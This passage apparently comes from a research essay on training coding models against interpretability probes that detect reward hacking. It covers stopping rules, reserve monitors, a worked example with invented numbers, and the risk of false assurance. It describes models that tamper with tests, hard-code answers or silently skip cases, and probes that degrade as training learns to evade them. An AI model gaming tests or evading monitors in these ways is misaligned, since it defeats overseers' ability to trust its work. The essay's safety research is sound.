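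- The share of correct answers falls below half its starting level, which Wong and colleagues treat as a sign that the run has degenerated.

The first rule requires someone to check answers the probe did not flag. If a reviewer reads 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds no hacks, the hack rate among unflagged answers is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. A developer who read only flagged answers would learn nothing about what the probe misses.

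In Aether's experiments, monitors that degraded usually did so gradually, so the team suggests checking them a few times during a run. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that rejecting bad models early, while they are weaker, probably works better than waiting until the end. Each check should lead only to a decision to stop or continue, so that the reserve doesn't become a training signal. If the run stops, the developer should find out what the probe missed before restarting, because a larger penalty would favour the same misses more strongly. The developer should replace a reserve that has guided several restarts.

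After training, the developer should also reset the thresholds of any monitor still in use. This can't correct for degradation, but it can correct for evasion when hacks score lower than before and still higher than honest answers.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to use a probe against reward hacking in a large coding model. In this example, with invented numbers, a hack or a correct program earns 3.5 points, a wrong program that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged answer loses 3. The model solves half the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earns 2 points on average before penalties. Honest attempts therefore score higher than hacks on average only if t − f, the probe's flag rate on hacks minus its flag rate on honest attempts, exceeds 0.5.

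The developer has fixed every known flaw in the tests. The best text judge catches 60% of the remaining hacks, and the probe catches 70% of those the judge misses. On new problems, the probe catches 80% of hacks with a false-positive rate of 5%, which is slightly worse than on the data used to fit it but still useful.

Removing the information the probe reads lowers hacking from 20% of answers to 8%, while removing random directions lowers it to 19%. Adding the direction increases hacking. The share of problems solved honestly falls by only one percentage point, and refusals don't change. The signal therefore helps cause hacking, but 40% of the hacking remains when it is removed. This rules out putting the probe in the loss, because training could then favour ways of hacking that don't depend on the signal.

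The developer then separates the hacks into three kinds.

| Kind of hack | Share of hacks | Recall | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with tests | 50% | 88% | 0.83 |
| Hard-coding answers | 40% | 81% | 0.76 |
| Silently skipping difficult cases | 10% | 35% | 0.30 |

The overall recall of 80% had hidden a problem with one kind of hack. Skipping difficult cases would average 2.45 points, against 1.85 for honest work, so training would probably turn the rarest hack into the most common one. The developer labels 400 more examples of skipping and refits the probe. On another fresh set, its recall for skipping is 72% and its false-positive rate is 6%, so t − f is 0.66. Skipping now averages 1.34 points and honest work 1.82. Because refitting changed the probe's direction, the developer repeats the earlier tests, and the results barely change.

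The developer holds back hidden tests, the text judge and a second probe fitted to different data as checks. The hidden tests catch three quarters of the hacks the training probe misses. The developer then runs a trial on a 4-billion-parameter model with a loophole planted to provide exact labels. The trial uses ten seeds for each method and as many answers as the planned run.

| Method | Runs that ended in hacking | Average drift on the live model |
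|---|---|---|
| No probe | 9 of 10 | −0.05 |
| Screening | 2 of 10 | −0.05 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0 of 10 | −0.06 |
| Penalty on the live model | 3 of 10 | −0.20 |

The hidden tests and the judge still work after the trial with the frozen copy, but the second probe's AUROC has fallen from 0.95 to 0.80. The developer removes that probe from the list of reserves and approves one run of the large model, with the reward coming from a frozen copy. The evidence doesn't support a penalty on the live model.

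At the start of that run, the probe flags 10% of answers and the hidden tests find hacks in 5%. By step 300, the probe flags only 3%, but the hidden tests find hacks in 4%. Penalties have fallen by more than two thirds while hacking has hardly changed, so the developer stops the run and returns to the last checkpoint at which the two measures agreed. The probe remains in use as a monitor while people label the hacks it missed.

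### Too slow, or falsely reassuring?

A laboratory racing its competitors may be unwilling to work through all seven gates. Nanda expected internal signals to stay out of frontier training for some time because large training systems are hard to change. A commenter disagreed, estimating that they could make the necessary changes in a few days at most, with little risk to the rest of the system. Nanda conceded that adding a probe's score to the reward would be only "fairly annoying", though he still thought laboratories would want a significant gain first. If the commenter is right, testing the probe will take much longer than installing it, and laboratories will be strongly tempted to skip the tests.

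However, most of the gates reuse one set of labelled answers, and a weak probe will usually fail before the expensive trial. Any large laboratory could run the trial. Wong and colleagues completed 670 runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with support from a research training programme. The labelling work is harder to reduce, especially for behaviours that experts struggle to recognise. A developer who can't label the behaviour also can't measure the probe's recall, so speed is a poor reason to go ahead with training.

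False assurance is a more serious worry. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and passing a set of gates could easily produce it. Suppose a useless probe has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A team that tries 20 useless probes has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, and a report on that probe alone would look convincing. The developer should therefore record every candidate and retest the chosen one on data not used to choose it.

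Better records won't help if a model behaves differently in a trial, or if a large model finds a strategy no small one could. The gates give the least protection against a very capable model with aims of its own. They are better at rejecting bad signals than at certifying good ones, and passing them justifies only one use of a signal in one run, with the stopping rules in force. Refusing to use any imperfect signal isn't a safe default either, because developers will still train on something. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that developers should probably include some proxies for alignment in training, and choose carefully which to train on and which to keep for evaluation.
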